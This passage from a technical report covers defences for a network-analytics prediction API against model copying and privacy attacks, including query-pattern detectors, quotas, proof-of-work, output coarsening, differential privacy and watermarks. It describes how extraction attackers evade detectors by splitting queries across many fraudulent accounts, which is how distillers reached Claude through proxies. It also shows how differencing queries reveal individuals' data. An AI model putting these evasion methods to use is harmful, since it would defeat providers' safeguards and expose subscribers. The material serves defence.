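3. It repeats this for every call. To save storage, it keeps a row for later comparisons only if the row is far enough from those already kept.
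4. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards the extreme ones and measures how closely the rest follow a bell curve.
5. If the fit is worse than a threshold that the provider has set from honest traffic, it raises an alarm.

PRADA relies on a difference between natural and artificial inputs. Distances between unrelated photographs vary and roughly follow a bell curve. Extraction attacks at the time made new inputs by shifting old ones in fixed steps, so many of the distances were nearly equal. In tests on image classifiers, PRADA detected every extraction attack then known and raised no false alarms.

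Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could add dummy queries to restore the bell curve, though this would take extra calls. In 2020, Atli, Szyller and colleagues from the same group concluded in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* that a realistic attacker could copy complex models and evade the defenses known at the time. One reason is that attackers can query with ordinary photographs instead of artificial ones.

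SEAT, a later detector by Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021), looks for accounts that send suspiciously similar inputs. It raised attackers' costs by a factor of 3.8 to 16, even when they adapted to it. That increase would matter much more to an attacker who needs a million calls than to one who needs 21.

PRADA might also flag honest customers of the congestion service every day. A cell's measurements change little in 15 minutes, so most rows would lie very close to that cell's previous row, while a sudden change or a newly installed cell would produce a large distance. The distances could then form a tall peak with a long tail instead of the bell curve that PRADA checks for. An attacker who drew random rows from a smooth distribution might pass.

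A gap remains between laboratory tests and real services. *From Models to Services* found that researchers evaluate defenses on production services at less than half the rate at which they evaluate attacks. Zhao and colleagues describe extraction defenses as fragmented, which makes it hard for a provider to choose one. A vendor considering a published detector should run it on its own traffic before relying on the published false alarm rate.

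### Estimating what a caller has learned

A provider can also estimate how good a copy of the model a caller could make from the answers it has received. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues at IBM proposed such a monitor in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2018). The monitor trains a decision tree on one caller's queries and the service's answers. It then uses a separate set of records from the model's owner to measure how much of the real model's information the tree has captured, and warns the owner when the share passes a chosen level. A second version keeps summaries of how much of the input space several callers have covered together, in case they are colluding.

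The researchers tested both versions on decision trees hosted by BigML. For a model with 20 inputs, the computation is small enough to repeat every night with several types of surrogate.

The monitor measures how closely a customer could copy the model using the answers it has received, not whether it intends to. If 48,000 ordinary answers are enough to train a surrogate that agrees with the target on 92% of records, every customer that receives that many will reach 92%, and an alarm set at 90% would flag them all, including those that never train a surrogate. The figure is more useful for decisions that don't depend on whether a customer is copying the model, such as how often to retrain, what to charge and how much each answer should reveal.

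The monitor can also reveal an unusual choice of queries. Suppose its copy of the model usually needs 20,000 of a customer's calls to reach 90%, but needs only 2,000 from a new customer. Either the new customer has an unusually varied network, or someone is choosing queries that reveal more about the model. The vendor could then ask where the measurements come from.

### Copying through thousands of accounts

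All these tests look at one caller's record, or at a group that the provider already suspects. An attacker can divide its queries among accounts so that each record looks modest. The best evidence of this comes from commercial language models, where companies train their own models on a rival's answers, which AI companies call distillation. Distillation is legitimate when a company uses it on its own models, but the campaigns that Anthropic describes violate its terms.

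In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average account made about 670 exchanges in the whole campaign, so a lifetime quota of 1,000 calls per account would not have stopped it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger campaigns and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to the technology company Alibaba. The table shows its figures for three companies per account per day.

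| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | Under 860 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests passed on to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | Under 6 |

The honest congestion customer makes over 50 times as many calls in a day as Alibaba's average account did at the peak, though some accounts will have been far busier than that average and others idle.

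These companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access and open accounts with false identities, stolen cards or stolen API keys. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Anthropic made the attributions itself and has a commercial interest in the dispute. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the general accusation in a joint advisory (2026), although they may have relied partly on the same companies' records. The number of exchanges does not show how much the copying helped, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats as the core question.

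To find an attack divided among accounts, a provider first links accounts that share payment methods, network addresses or registration details, or that start and stop together. It then pools each group's queries and tests them together. Finally, it looks for an organization behind the group so that it can act against all the accounts at once. Anthropic describes identical patterns, shared payments and coordinated timing across DeepSeek's accounts. It also describes variations of one prompt that arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts.

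A congestion vendor could not rely on all the same signs. Its customers send numbers in a fixed format, so there is no wording to recognize. Many will call the API on the quarter hour, which makes honest accounts look coordinated. Comparing every pair of accounts could also produce many false links. Among 2,000 accounts there are 1,999,000 pairs, so a test that wrongly linked one pair in 1,000 would make about 2,000 such errors.

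The vendor has one advantage over Anthropic because few companies have a plausible reason to send measurements from hundreds of cells. It can ask each new customer to show that it operates a network, and set the quota by the number of cells. A fraudster would struggle to pass off 24,000 fake accounts as mobile operators. But an operator that offers congestion levels to any developer with a payment card lacks this advantage, much like Anthropic.

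The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, use out of proportion to the subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. They also advise providers to compare activity with each other. The first sign would cause false alarms on the congestion service, because an honest operator that connects its 500 cells makes 48,000 calls on its first day.

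### How well the defenses have worked at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. A provider can measure only the copying it finds, so attackers who escaped detection both before and after the change would not affect that figure. Anthropic also changed several things at once, including what its answers reveal, so the overall result cannot show how much detection contributed.

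Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false alarm rate under 0.1% for the detectors, and notes that customers may pay for legitimate requests that the detectors block. If the congestion vendor blocked 0.1% of legitimate calls, the customer would lose 48 forecasts a day. It would pay about five cents a day for them at the assumed price, so the missing forecasts would matter more than the bill. If the vendor suspended accounts at the first alarm, it would cut off the honest customer after half an hour on average.

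The financial journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack, and tightens the limits on accounts that keep trying. Because distillers are paying customers, Anthropic has also given up what it calls meaningful revenue. This conflict between security and revenue would be greater for a small vendor with one very large account.

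### Making calls cost computing time

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) proposes making every caller solve a puzzle before it can read each answer. The puzzle gets harder as the caller's queries reveal more about the model, so the API provider doesn't have to decide which callers are honest.

The service computes the prediction but withholds it until the caller solves a puzzle. It first estimates how much information the query reveals, using a method from differential privacy and a group of models trained on separate parts of the data. The more these models disagree on a row, the more the answer reveals about any one part. The service then sends the caller a piece of text and a difficulty k. The caller adds a number to the text, runs both through a hash function, which turns them into an unpredictable string of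 bits, and tries new numbers until the string starts with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The service can check the solution with a single calculation before releasing the answer.

In the researchers' experiments, this raised attackers' computing effort by up to 100 times, while regular users' effort at most doubled. Suppose a regular user's congestion query took a tenth of a second of computing and an attacker's took ten seconds. The regular user would spend 80 minutes of computing time a day. An attacker would need seven hours for the 2,520 calls that copy a small network, but only three and a half minutes for the 21 calls that copy a logistic model.

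An attacker who sends ordinary rows does no more work than an ordinary customer. Attackers can also solve puzzles in parallel, or on computers they have broken into, whereas a customer with modest equipment has to buy more. The scheme suits an open service with many anonymous callers better than a vendor with a few dozen contracts. Anthropic charges money instead of requiring puzzles. 许 reports that since 24 September 2026 the company has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false alarm rate is below 0.1%.

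### When copying looks like honest use

A provider might hope that a better detector will eventually solve the problem. Statistics sets a limit on that hope. Let D be the greatest difference between the probabilities that honest and copying traffic assign to any possible set of records. D is 0 if the two kinds of traffic follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. For any test,

share of copiers caught ≤ share of honest callers flagged + D.

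If D is 0.05 and the provider accepts false alarms for 0.1% of honest callers, no test can catch more than 5.1% of copiers. Logs are worth keeping for months, because small differences add up and a longer record usually increases D. But a rival operator that sends its own cells' measurements every 15 minutes looks the same to the vendor as an honest customer. It becomes a copier when it trains a surrogate on the stored answers, and it does that on its own computers, where the vendor can't see it.

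Karchmer (2023) showed that an attacker may be able to hide even without behaving exactly like a customer. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* considers all defenses that look for copying in the distribution of a caller's queries and run in a reasonable time. Such a defense should let honest callers use the model freely and stop anyone from copying it. Karchmer proved that none of them can guarantee both for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds.

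The proof constructs an attack that learns the model through queries no efficient detector can tell from an honest user's, much as no one without the key can tell an encrypted message from random text. No efficient detector can therefore guarantee catching every attacker, but detectors can still be useful. Real attackers reuse payment cards and repeat prompts thousands of times, and a provider can catch them through these mistakes. The theorem also doesn't rule out defenses that change the answers or rely on contracts.

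### Setting the limits and handling alerts

The congestion vendor could set its limits as follows:

1. Record four weeks of honest use for each customer, including its largest burst, its busiest day and its retries after an outage.
2. Set the bucket from these figures. With 10% to spare, the example customer gets a burst of 550 and 0.611 tokens a second, so it can make at most about 53,350 calls in a day.
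3. Set a quota for the whole organization, based on the number of cells it operates. A customer with 50 cells needs a tenth of the allowance.
4. Run the detectors on past logs without acting on them. Have the team that tests for model copying add its own attacks, including one that sends only ordinary rows and one that divides its calls among 20 accounts.
5. Choose thresholds by how many honest customers each would affect in a month, and keep any detector that flags too many as a source of background information.

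The number of false alarms depends on how long the detector runs. Suppose 1,000 company accounts include five copiers, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts each day. If the errors are independent from day to day, it will flag about 259 honest accounts, or 26% of them, within 30 days. Even if it caught all five copiers, 98% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. The API provider should therefore investigate an alert before penalizing the account.

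| What the vendor observes | Response | Effect on an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Calls above the rate limit | Refuse them and state when to retry | A short delay |
| One weak sign, such as unusual inputs | Log it and keep answering | None |
| Two independent signs | Freeze the allowance at its normal level and ask the customer for an explanation | Cannot expand until the vendor replies |
| Evidence that links several accounts | Combine their quotas and verify who owns them | Paperwork, and possibly a lower limit |
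| Confirmed copying or a stolen key | Suspend all the linked accounts together and keep the logs | A thief's victim needs a new key within minutes |

Suspending linked accounts together gives an attacker less chance to move its traffic, as Alibaba did. The vendor should avoid revealing which call caused an alert. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then built a larger attack from the ones that worked. An honest customer still needs a reason it can respond to, such as "we could not verify the source of your measurements", and a person to contact.

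A provider can apply a new control first to the accounts that pose the most risk. Anthropic first restricted the editing of earlier parts of a conversation for accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the highest concentration of abuse. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic support page, explains that the change could break legitimate software and offers developers a setting that lets their requests go through with some of the model's earlier reasoning removed. Anthropic later extended the restriction to all accounts on its newest models. A vendor of congestion forecasts could likewise try a new detector on new customers first, with a fallback so that they still receive forecasts.

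To measure the harm, the vendor should count refused and delayed calls, wrongly suspended customers, and the time it took to restore each one. It should also ask what the missing forecasts would have shown. A festival or a power failure produces the kind of unusual measurements that a detector flags, so false alarms may cluster in the hours when the operator most needs forecasts. A refusal rate of 0.1% over a month could hide a complete loss of forecasts for one cell on the night of a concert.

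A trial with few customers is weak evidence that the detector rarely suspends honest ones. If the vendor has 40 honest customers and suspends none of them in a month, the true monthly rate of wrongful suspension could still be as high as 7%. The vendor can learn more by replaying queries from each customer's busiest and most unusual days through the detector, and by counting how often an honest account came within one alert of suspension.

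## Limiting what each answer reveals

The provider can limit what each answer contains, even for a caller that passes the access checks and stays within its quota. It can drop fields, report on larger areas and longer periods, round the probabilities, return only a label, refuse to report on small groups, or add noise. Each option in this list makes answers less useful to honest callers than the one before it. If a caller downloads the model, only noise added during training still applies.

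### Fewer fields and coarser answers

An NWDAF's reply can hold more than the caller needs. According to Oracle's product manual, *OCNWDAF Analytics*, a report from its NWDAF includes the time of the analysis, how long it stays valid and the confidence in the prediction, called a "probability assertion". Some reports also list subscribers' identifiers, and the caller may choose how many to receive. The operator should set that number instead, and make it zero for callers that only need a total. This prevents direct disclosure of identifiers and doesn't affect honest callers that never used the list.

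Dropping fields is much less effective against copying. If the congestion service returned only the winning level and its probability, each answer would give an attacker one equation instead of three. Copying the logistic model would then take at least 63 calls instead of 21, which is still under two minutes at the honest customer's call rate.

A movement model could return only the most likely next location instead of the top five. The search that Kouam and colleagues used to extract people's movements follows several paths at once, so this would hamper it. The search would still work on people with fixed routines, whose most likely path is usually the true one. In the Shanghai data, the basic recurrent network's top prediction was right 73.2% of the time, and the right place was among its top five predictions 80.2% of the time. An application that prepares for several possible places would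 lose seven percentage points of accuracy.

Reporting congestion for larger areas and longer periods mainly hinders tracking and jamming. A business customer who receives hourly levels for a district gets 24 answers a day instead of 96 and cannot tell which cell is busy. But even hourly data by district shows people's routines. *Differentially Private Multivariate Time Series Forecasting of Aggregated Human Mobility* (Arcolezi, Couchot and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Honest callers also miss short peaks, since 15 minutes of high congestion in an otherwise quiet hour may be reported as "low".

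Shorter forecasts may also protect the training data. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) tested membership inference on models of brain signals and electricity use, and found that the models leaked more when they predicted further ahead. If a route planner needs only the next two hours, the API could return a two-hour forecast instead of a 12-hour one.

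### Rounding and labels

Rounding to one decimal place changes the answer 0.05, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. An attacker solving for the model's parameters then needs more calls, and an attacker testing whether a row was in the training data gets a less precise signal. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, a model that had trained on the row was 2.7 times as likely to give the unrounded answer as one that had not. After rounding, the exact probabilities could correspond to any ratio from about 0.6 to 17.

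The attacker can adjust by rounding its shadow models' answers in the same way. If it is testing for an operator's whole dataset, it can average thousands of rows, and much of the rounding error will cancel out. Rounding has little effect on most honest callers, but a caller that uses 0.90 as its threshold for acting can no longer distinguish 0.86 from 0.94.

Returning only the label goes further, raising the minimum number of calls needed to copy the logistic model from 21 to about 620 and blocking the membership tests that need probabilities. However, an attacker that can choose its inputs can estimate the missing confidence. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) found that training records tend to lie further than other records from the boundary where the model's decision changes. Against the congestion service, an attacker could send a candidate row and 100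 slightly altered copies. If 97 copies keep the original label, the row lies further from a boundary than one for which only 80 do, and is more likely to have been in the training data.

Li and Zhang also trained a surrogate on the labels and ran the membership test on it. In some cases their attacks outperformed earlier ones that used scores. According to *OSLO* (2024), however, label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to identify many members at low false positive rates. At 101 calls per candidate, the honest customer's daily allowance is enough to test only 475 rows, and the near-identical copies of each row are easy to spot in a log. Returning only labels is a much stronger protection against a business customer that makes analytics requests, because that customer cannot alter the inputs.

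### When software acts on the confidence value

Hiding the confidence value may break an honest customer's automation. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* describes a prototype in which the core component that manages data sessions receives analytics and responds to them without human involvement. Such software needs the confidence value to determine how reliable a prediction is. If a model chooses among four congestion levels, it returns the same label, "high", whether the probability of that level is 0.95 or 0.30.

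*US 12621231 B2*, a network analytics patent by Subramanya, Ali-Tolppa and Kajó, describes a system in which the caller can include a minimum confidence in its request. The caller chooses the minimum based on how serious a mistaken response would be. Moving hundreds of sessions to another cell might require 0.9, while a warning on an engineer's screen might require only 0.6. The network sends a notification only when the prediction meets the minimum.

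A provider that wants to hide its probabilities can compare each prediction with the minimum probability at which the caller would act, and return only "act" or "do not act". The minimum has to stay fixed, for example in the contract. Otherwise, a caller could repeat one request with a minimum of 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on, and learn the probability to within one percentage point in seven requests.

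### Minimum group sizes

Many operators publish counts of devices only when the group is large enough. Arcolezi and colleagues report that in France, an operator using call records for anything but billing must anonymize them almost immediately, for instance within 15 minutes, and may process them only if enough people are present. A minimum group size stops an API user from asking directly about one person. It also leaves gaps in the data in the countryside and at night, when few phones are active.

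The rule fails if a caller can subtract one answer from another. Suppose the operator refuses to report on fewer than 20 devices. A customer asks how many devices are in a district and receives 50. It then asks about the same district without one farm and receives 49. Both answers are well above the minimum, but

50 − 49 = 1,

so exactly one device is at the farm. If only one person lives there, the customer knows that this person is probably at home.

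Averages can reveal one device's data in the same way. If the 50 devices receive an average of 4.0 megabits per second, and the 49 excluding the one at the farm receive an average of 3.0, the totals are 200 and 147, so the device at the farm receives 53 megabits per second.

The operator could refuse a request that differs from an earlier one by only a few devices, but a caller can get around that check with three requests. If areas A, B and C hold 1, 30 and 30 devices, the caller can ask for the counts in A and B together (31), A and C together (31), and B and C together (60). No two of these requests differ by only a few devices, yet (31 + 31 − 60) / 2 = 1 gives the count for A. Two customers could also divide the requests between them and combine the answers.

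Publishing one fixed set of areas and periods that never overlap is safer than letting callers define their own. The operator must still leave out a district's total if that total would reveal a count it has hidden. Honest callers cannot define an area that suits them, such as a delivery zone.

Even fixed areas leave some risk, because an attacker can combine many counts. Guan and colleagues tested an attack on hourly location counts. Adding light noise and also hiding counts of one or less barely weakened it. When the attacker knew all the target's visits, the attack's AUC on phone records stayed above 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

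### Noise aimed at a particular attack

Noise can target a known attack or limit every possible one. Shi and Sagduyu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack and Defense for Wireless Signal Classifiers with Deep Learning*, proposed an early defense of the targeted kind for a model that recognizes radio devices by their signals:

1. The provider trains its own membership attack, using signals that it knows were or were not in the training data.
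2. For each answer, it searches for changes to the scores that bring this attack's verdict close to 0.5, a coin toss. The class with the highest score must stay the same.
3. It leaves the highest score in place and shuffles the others.

In a test with 20 known devices, where the non-member signals came from another device, the defense cut an attacker's accuracy from 97.88% to 50%. In a harder test, where the same devices produced both member and non-member signals, the attack was weaker even without the defense, and the defense reduced its accuracy by only about 5%.

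The 50% figure is weak evidence of how well the defense would work against an attacker who adapts. Shi and Sagduyu trained the attack on undefended scores and did not retrain it. When given altered scores, it classified every signal as a member, and any attacker would notice that something was wrong. The provider's own attack, which the noise was designed to defeat, still got 62% right. An attacker could collect altered scores for signals whose membership it knows and train a new attack on them.

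An attacker could also ignore the scores. The Shi and Sagduyu defense never changes the winning class, so a label-only attack receives the same answers with or without it. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) tested such attacks against MemGuard, a similar defense for other classifiers, and they worked almost as well with the defense as without it. The same conclusion applies to rounding scores and returning fewer of them, which hide a model's confidence but don't change its decisions. Nobody has shown that the Shi and Sagduyu defense works against an adaptive attacker, and the MemGuard result is a good reason to expect that it would not.

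The defense would also damage the congestion service. Shuffling could turn 0.05, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.20 into 0.20, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.15. "Medium" would still have the highest probability, but "none" would appear more likely than "high", the reverse of what the model predicted.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits all attacks on membership, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It applies to a procedure K that involves chance, such as training a model with random noise or publishing a noisy count. Take any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record or one person, and any set S of possible outputs. K is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

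P(K(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D₂) is in S) + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and providers usually set it well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

The bound on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the outputs that lead an attacker to say "member". If the person was in the data, the probability of such an output is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If not, it is the false positive rate (FPR). Therefore, as *That which we call private* (2019) states,

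TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and 1% false positives, the attack can identify at most 2.718 × 1% = 2.7% of members. The bound holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other record in the data. The table gives the limits for other values, also with δ = 0.

| ε | Most members an attack can catch at 1% false positives | Highest possible precision if 1% of candidates are members |
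|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 99.6% |

For ε = 5 and above, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so the table uses a tighter one, derived by applying the definition to the outputs for which the attacker answers "non-member".

*What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes ε values up to 1 as strong and values up to 10 as realistic. At 10, the formal guarantee excludes almost nothing. Models trained at such values may still resist real attacks, because the guarantee assumes the worst case and real attackers know less. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows a pool of records and knows that the provider used a random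 half of them. It constructs a procedure that has no finite ε but still limits this attacker to being right two thirds of the time. A provider that relies on a large ε should therefore also run a membership audit, since that value alone doesn't show that its model is safe.

### A private model and a stream of private counts

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is a method called DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on a batch of records. DP-SGD first computes a separate adjustment for each record and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed limit. It then adds random noise in proportion to that limit before it changes the parameters, and it tracks the total privacy loss as training proceeds. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the noise narrows the gap that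 membership attacks exploit, between the model's errors on training records and its errors on new ones.

If a model is trained with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee covers the finished model and anything computed from it. A caller can't weaken the guarantee by sending a million queries, training a surrogate or downloading the parameters. Because the guarantee also holds for copies, it doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model as easily as any other.

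Differentially private training protects only the training data. If a business customer asks where a phone is now, the answer reveals the phone's current location, however the provider trained the model. Each retraining on the same people's data is also a new release. If the vendor retrains every week with ε = 1 and a subscriber's data is in every version, the simple sum of the ε values after a year is 52.

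Fresh counts behave differently from a finished model because every count uses the raw data again. Suppose an operator publishes the number of devices in each cell every 15 minutes and adds noise that gives each count ε = 0.1. A subscriber who stays in one cell all day is in 96 counts. Under basic composition, the rule that the losses from separate releases add up, the total is

96 × 0.1 = 9.6.

At that level, the bound would allow an attack with 1% false positives to identify more than 99.9% of members. More careful accounting gives an ε of about 5.7 with a δ of one in 100,000, which is still a weak guarantee. Moving between cells doesn't protect the subscriber, because a phone that leaves one cell's count enters another's.

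To keep the whole day at ε = 1, the operator would have to give each count an ε of about 0.0104. The standard noise for a count has an average size of 1/ε, so it would grow from 10 devices to 96. That is an error of about 11% in a stadium cell with 900 devices, but it would make the published count meaningless in a village cell with five. Publishing one count an hour instead of four would reduce the noise to 24 devices, so adding noise works well in combination with longer time intervals.

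The operator should also store each noisy count and give the same number to everyone who asks for it. If it drew new noise for each request, a caller could ask 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the typical error by a factor of ten.

### A record or a subscriber

A value of ε means little unless the provider says what it protects. Record-level protection hides whether a single row or visit was in the data, while subscriber-level protection hides everything that person contributed. Johansson and colleagues show that this difference matters in forecasting, where an attacker with several records from one person often identified every member without error.

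Guan and colleagues found that adding noise with ε = 0.5 for each visit did not stop their attack. Setting ε = 10 for a person's whole day of up to 20 visits produces the same noise, so it did not stop the attack either. The whole-day noise that stopped it had ε = 1 or less. A vendor that advertised "ε = 0.5" for single visits would seem to offer far more protection than one that advertised "ε = 10" for whole days, although their counts would be equally noisy.

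The same problem arises with companies. A vendor that protects each row of its training data does not hide which operators supplied the data, because each operator contributes millions of rows. To hide them, the vendor would have to protect each operator's entire contribution. With only 40 operators, the noise needed to hide any one of them would probably ruin the model.

The value of ε also depends on the rule for comparing datasets. Some providers compare datasets with and without one record, and others swap one record for another. Buchholz and colleagues explain that ε = 2 under the second rule is roughly as strong as ε = 1 under the first. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help buyers assess promises such as a vendor's claim that nobody can re-identify people in its data. A buyer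 of network analytics should at least ask for ε, δ, the unit protected, the rule for comparing datasets, and the period and number of releases that the total covers.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

The most relevant measurements come from Arcolezi and colleagues, who worked with the French operator Orange. They forecast the number of people in six regions of Paris half an hour ahead, using 65 days of counts for training and seven for testing. Without privacy protection, their best network had an average error of 1,214 people, compared with 1,504 for repeating the current count. To protect privacy, they either trained the network with DP-SGD or added noise to the counts before training. This raised the error by 0.57% to 2.8%, so even the worst private model kept most of the advantage over repeating the current count.

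The loss of accuracy was small partly because the regions are large. At ε = 0.0357 per half-hour sample, the noise formula gives a typical error of about 160 people in each count. That is under 4% of the smallest region's average count of 4,166 people, but 18% of the count in a busy cell with 900 devices. The results for Paris regions therefore don't show that forecasts for single cells would remain accurate. The accuracy figures also come from the best of ten training runs, and accuracy did not fall steadily as privacy increased, so differences of a percentage point may be due to chance.

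The guarantee is also much weaker for a subscriber than for a sample. The training period has 3,120 half-hour samples, so for someone who is in all of them, the total ε is 3,120 × 0.0357 = 111, which gives no useful bound. Arcolezi and colleagues point out that this is about 1.7 a day, in line with systems that companies use. For a single day, an attack with 1% false positives could then identify at most about 5.5% of members, ignoring the small δ.

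DP-SGD gave slightly better forecasts than noisy counts at the same ε, but it leaves the original counts in storage, where an intruder could read them. If the operator deletes the originals, noisy counts remain private even after a breach.

Individual movements are harder to protect. Buchholz and colleagues trained models to generate artificial journeys from two public collections of real ones. DP-SGD at ε = 10 made the output too poor for most practical uses, especially with the smaller collection. Diffusion models did best without privacy but generative adversarial networks did best with it, so a provider should compare several designs after adding privacy instead of converting the one it currently prefers. The guarantee covered a single journey, so a person with four journeys in the data could have a total ε of 40.

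Generating journeys is a different task from predicting someone's next cell, and Kouam and colleagues did not test a defense on the prediction models they audited. They suggest adding more noise during training for the people whose data a model memorizes most. That might preserve accuracy for everyone else, but it would provide no formal privacy guarantee unless the provider also accounted for how it chose those people.

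The provider can measure how much accuracy the congestion model loses by training it without DP-SGD and then with DP-SGD at several values of ε. It should report errors on unusual days separately, because DP-SGD reduces the influence of any record that calls for a large adjustment to the model. Records from festivals and power failures are likely to be affected.

### Watermarks as evidence of copying

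A watermark is a hidden pattern that a surrogate may pick up from the target's answers, so that the owner can later argue that someone copied the model. It does not make the model harder to copy. Zhao and colleagues list watermarking among the main defenses against extraction, along with altered answers, detection and differential privacy.

The congestion vendor could secretly choose some inputs and return a planted wrong level for each. If it later suspected that a rival had copied its model, it could send 100 of those inputs to the rival's service. If independently trained models returned the planted level for about five of them and the rival's model returned it for 60, the difference would be unlikely to be a coincidence. The vendor should give the list of inputs to a third party beforehand, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing them afterwards.

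Both kinds of input the vendor could choose have drawbacks. If the inputs resemble real cells, honest customers receive some of the wrong answers. Altering one answer in 1,000 would give the honest customer 48 false forecasts a day, yet the altered answers might still be too rare for a surrogate to learn. If the inputs are impossible cells, such as one with 900 devices and no traffic, honest customers never receive the wrong answers, but a copier that sends only ordinary rows doesn't receive them either. The vendor also needs access to the suspected copy, which it won't have if the rival uses the copy only inside the rival's own network.

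A provider can mark answers as well as models, which helps it trace resale. When two congestion levels are almost equally likely, it can choose between them differently for each customer. Twenty such cases allow 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns, enough to identify the customer whose answers are being resold. Honest customers lose little accuracy because either level was nearly as likely to be right. A reseller with two accounts could compare their answers and leave out those that differ.
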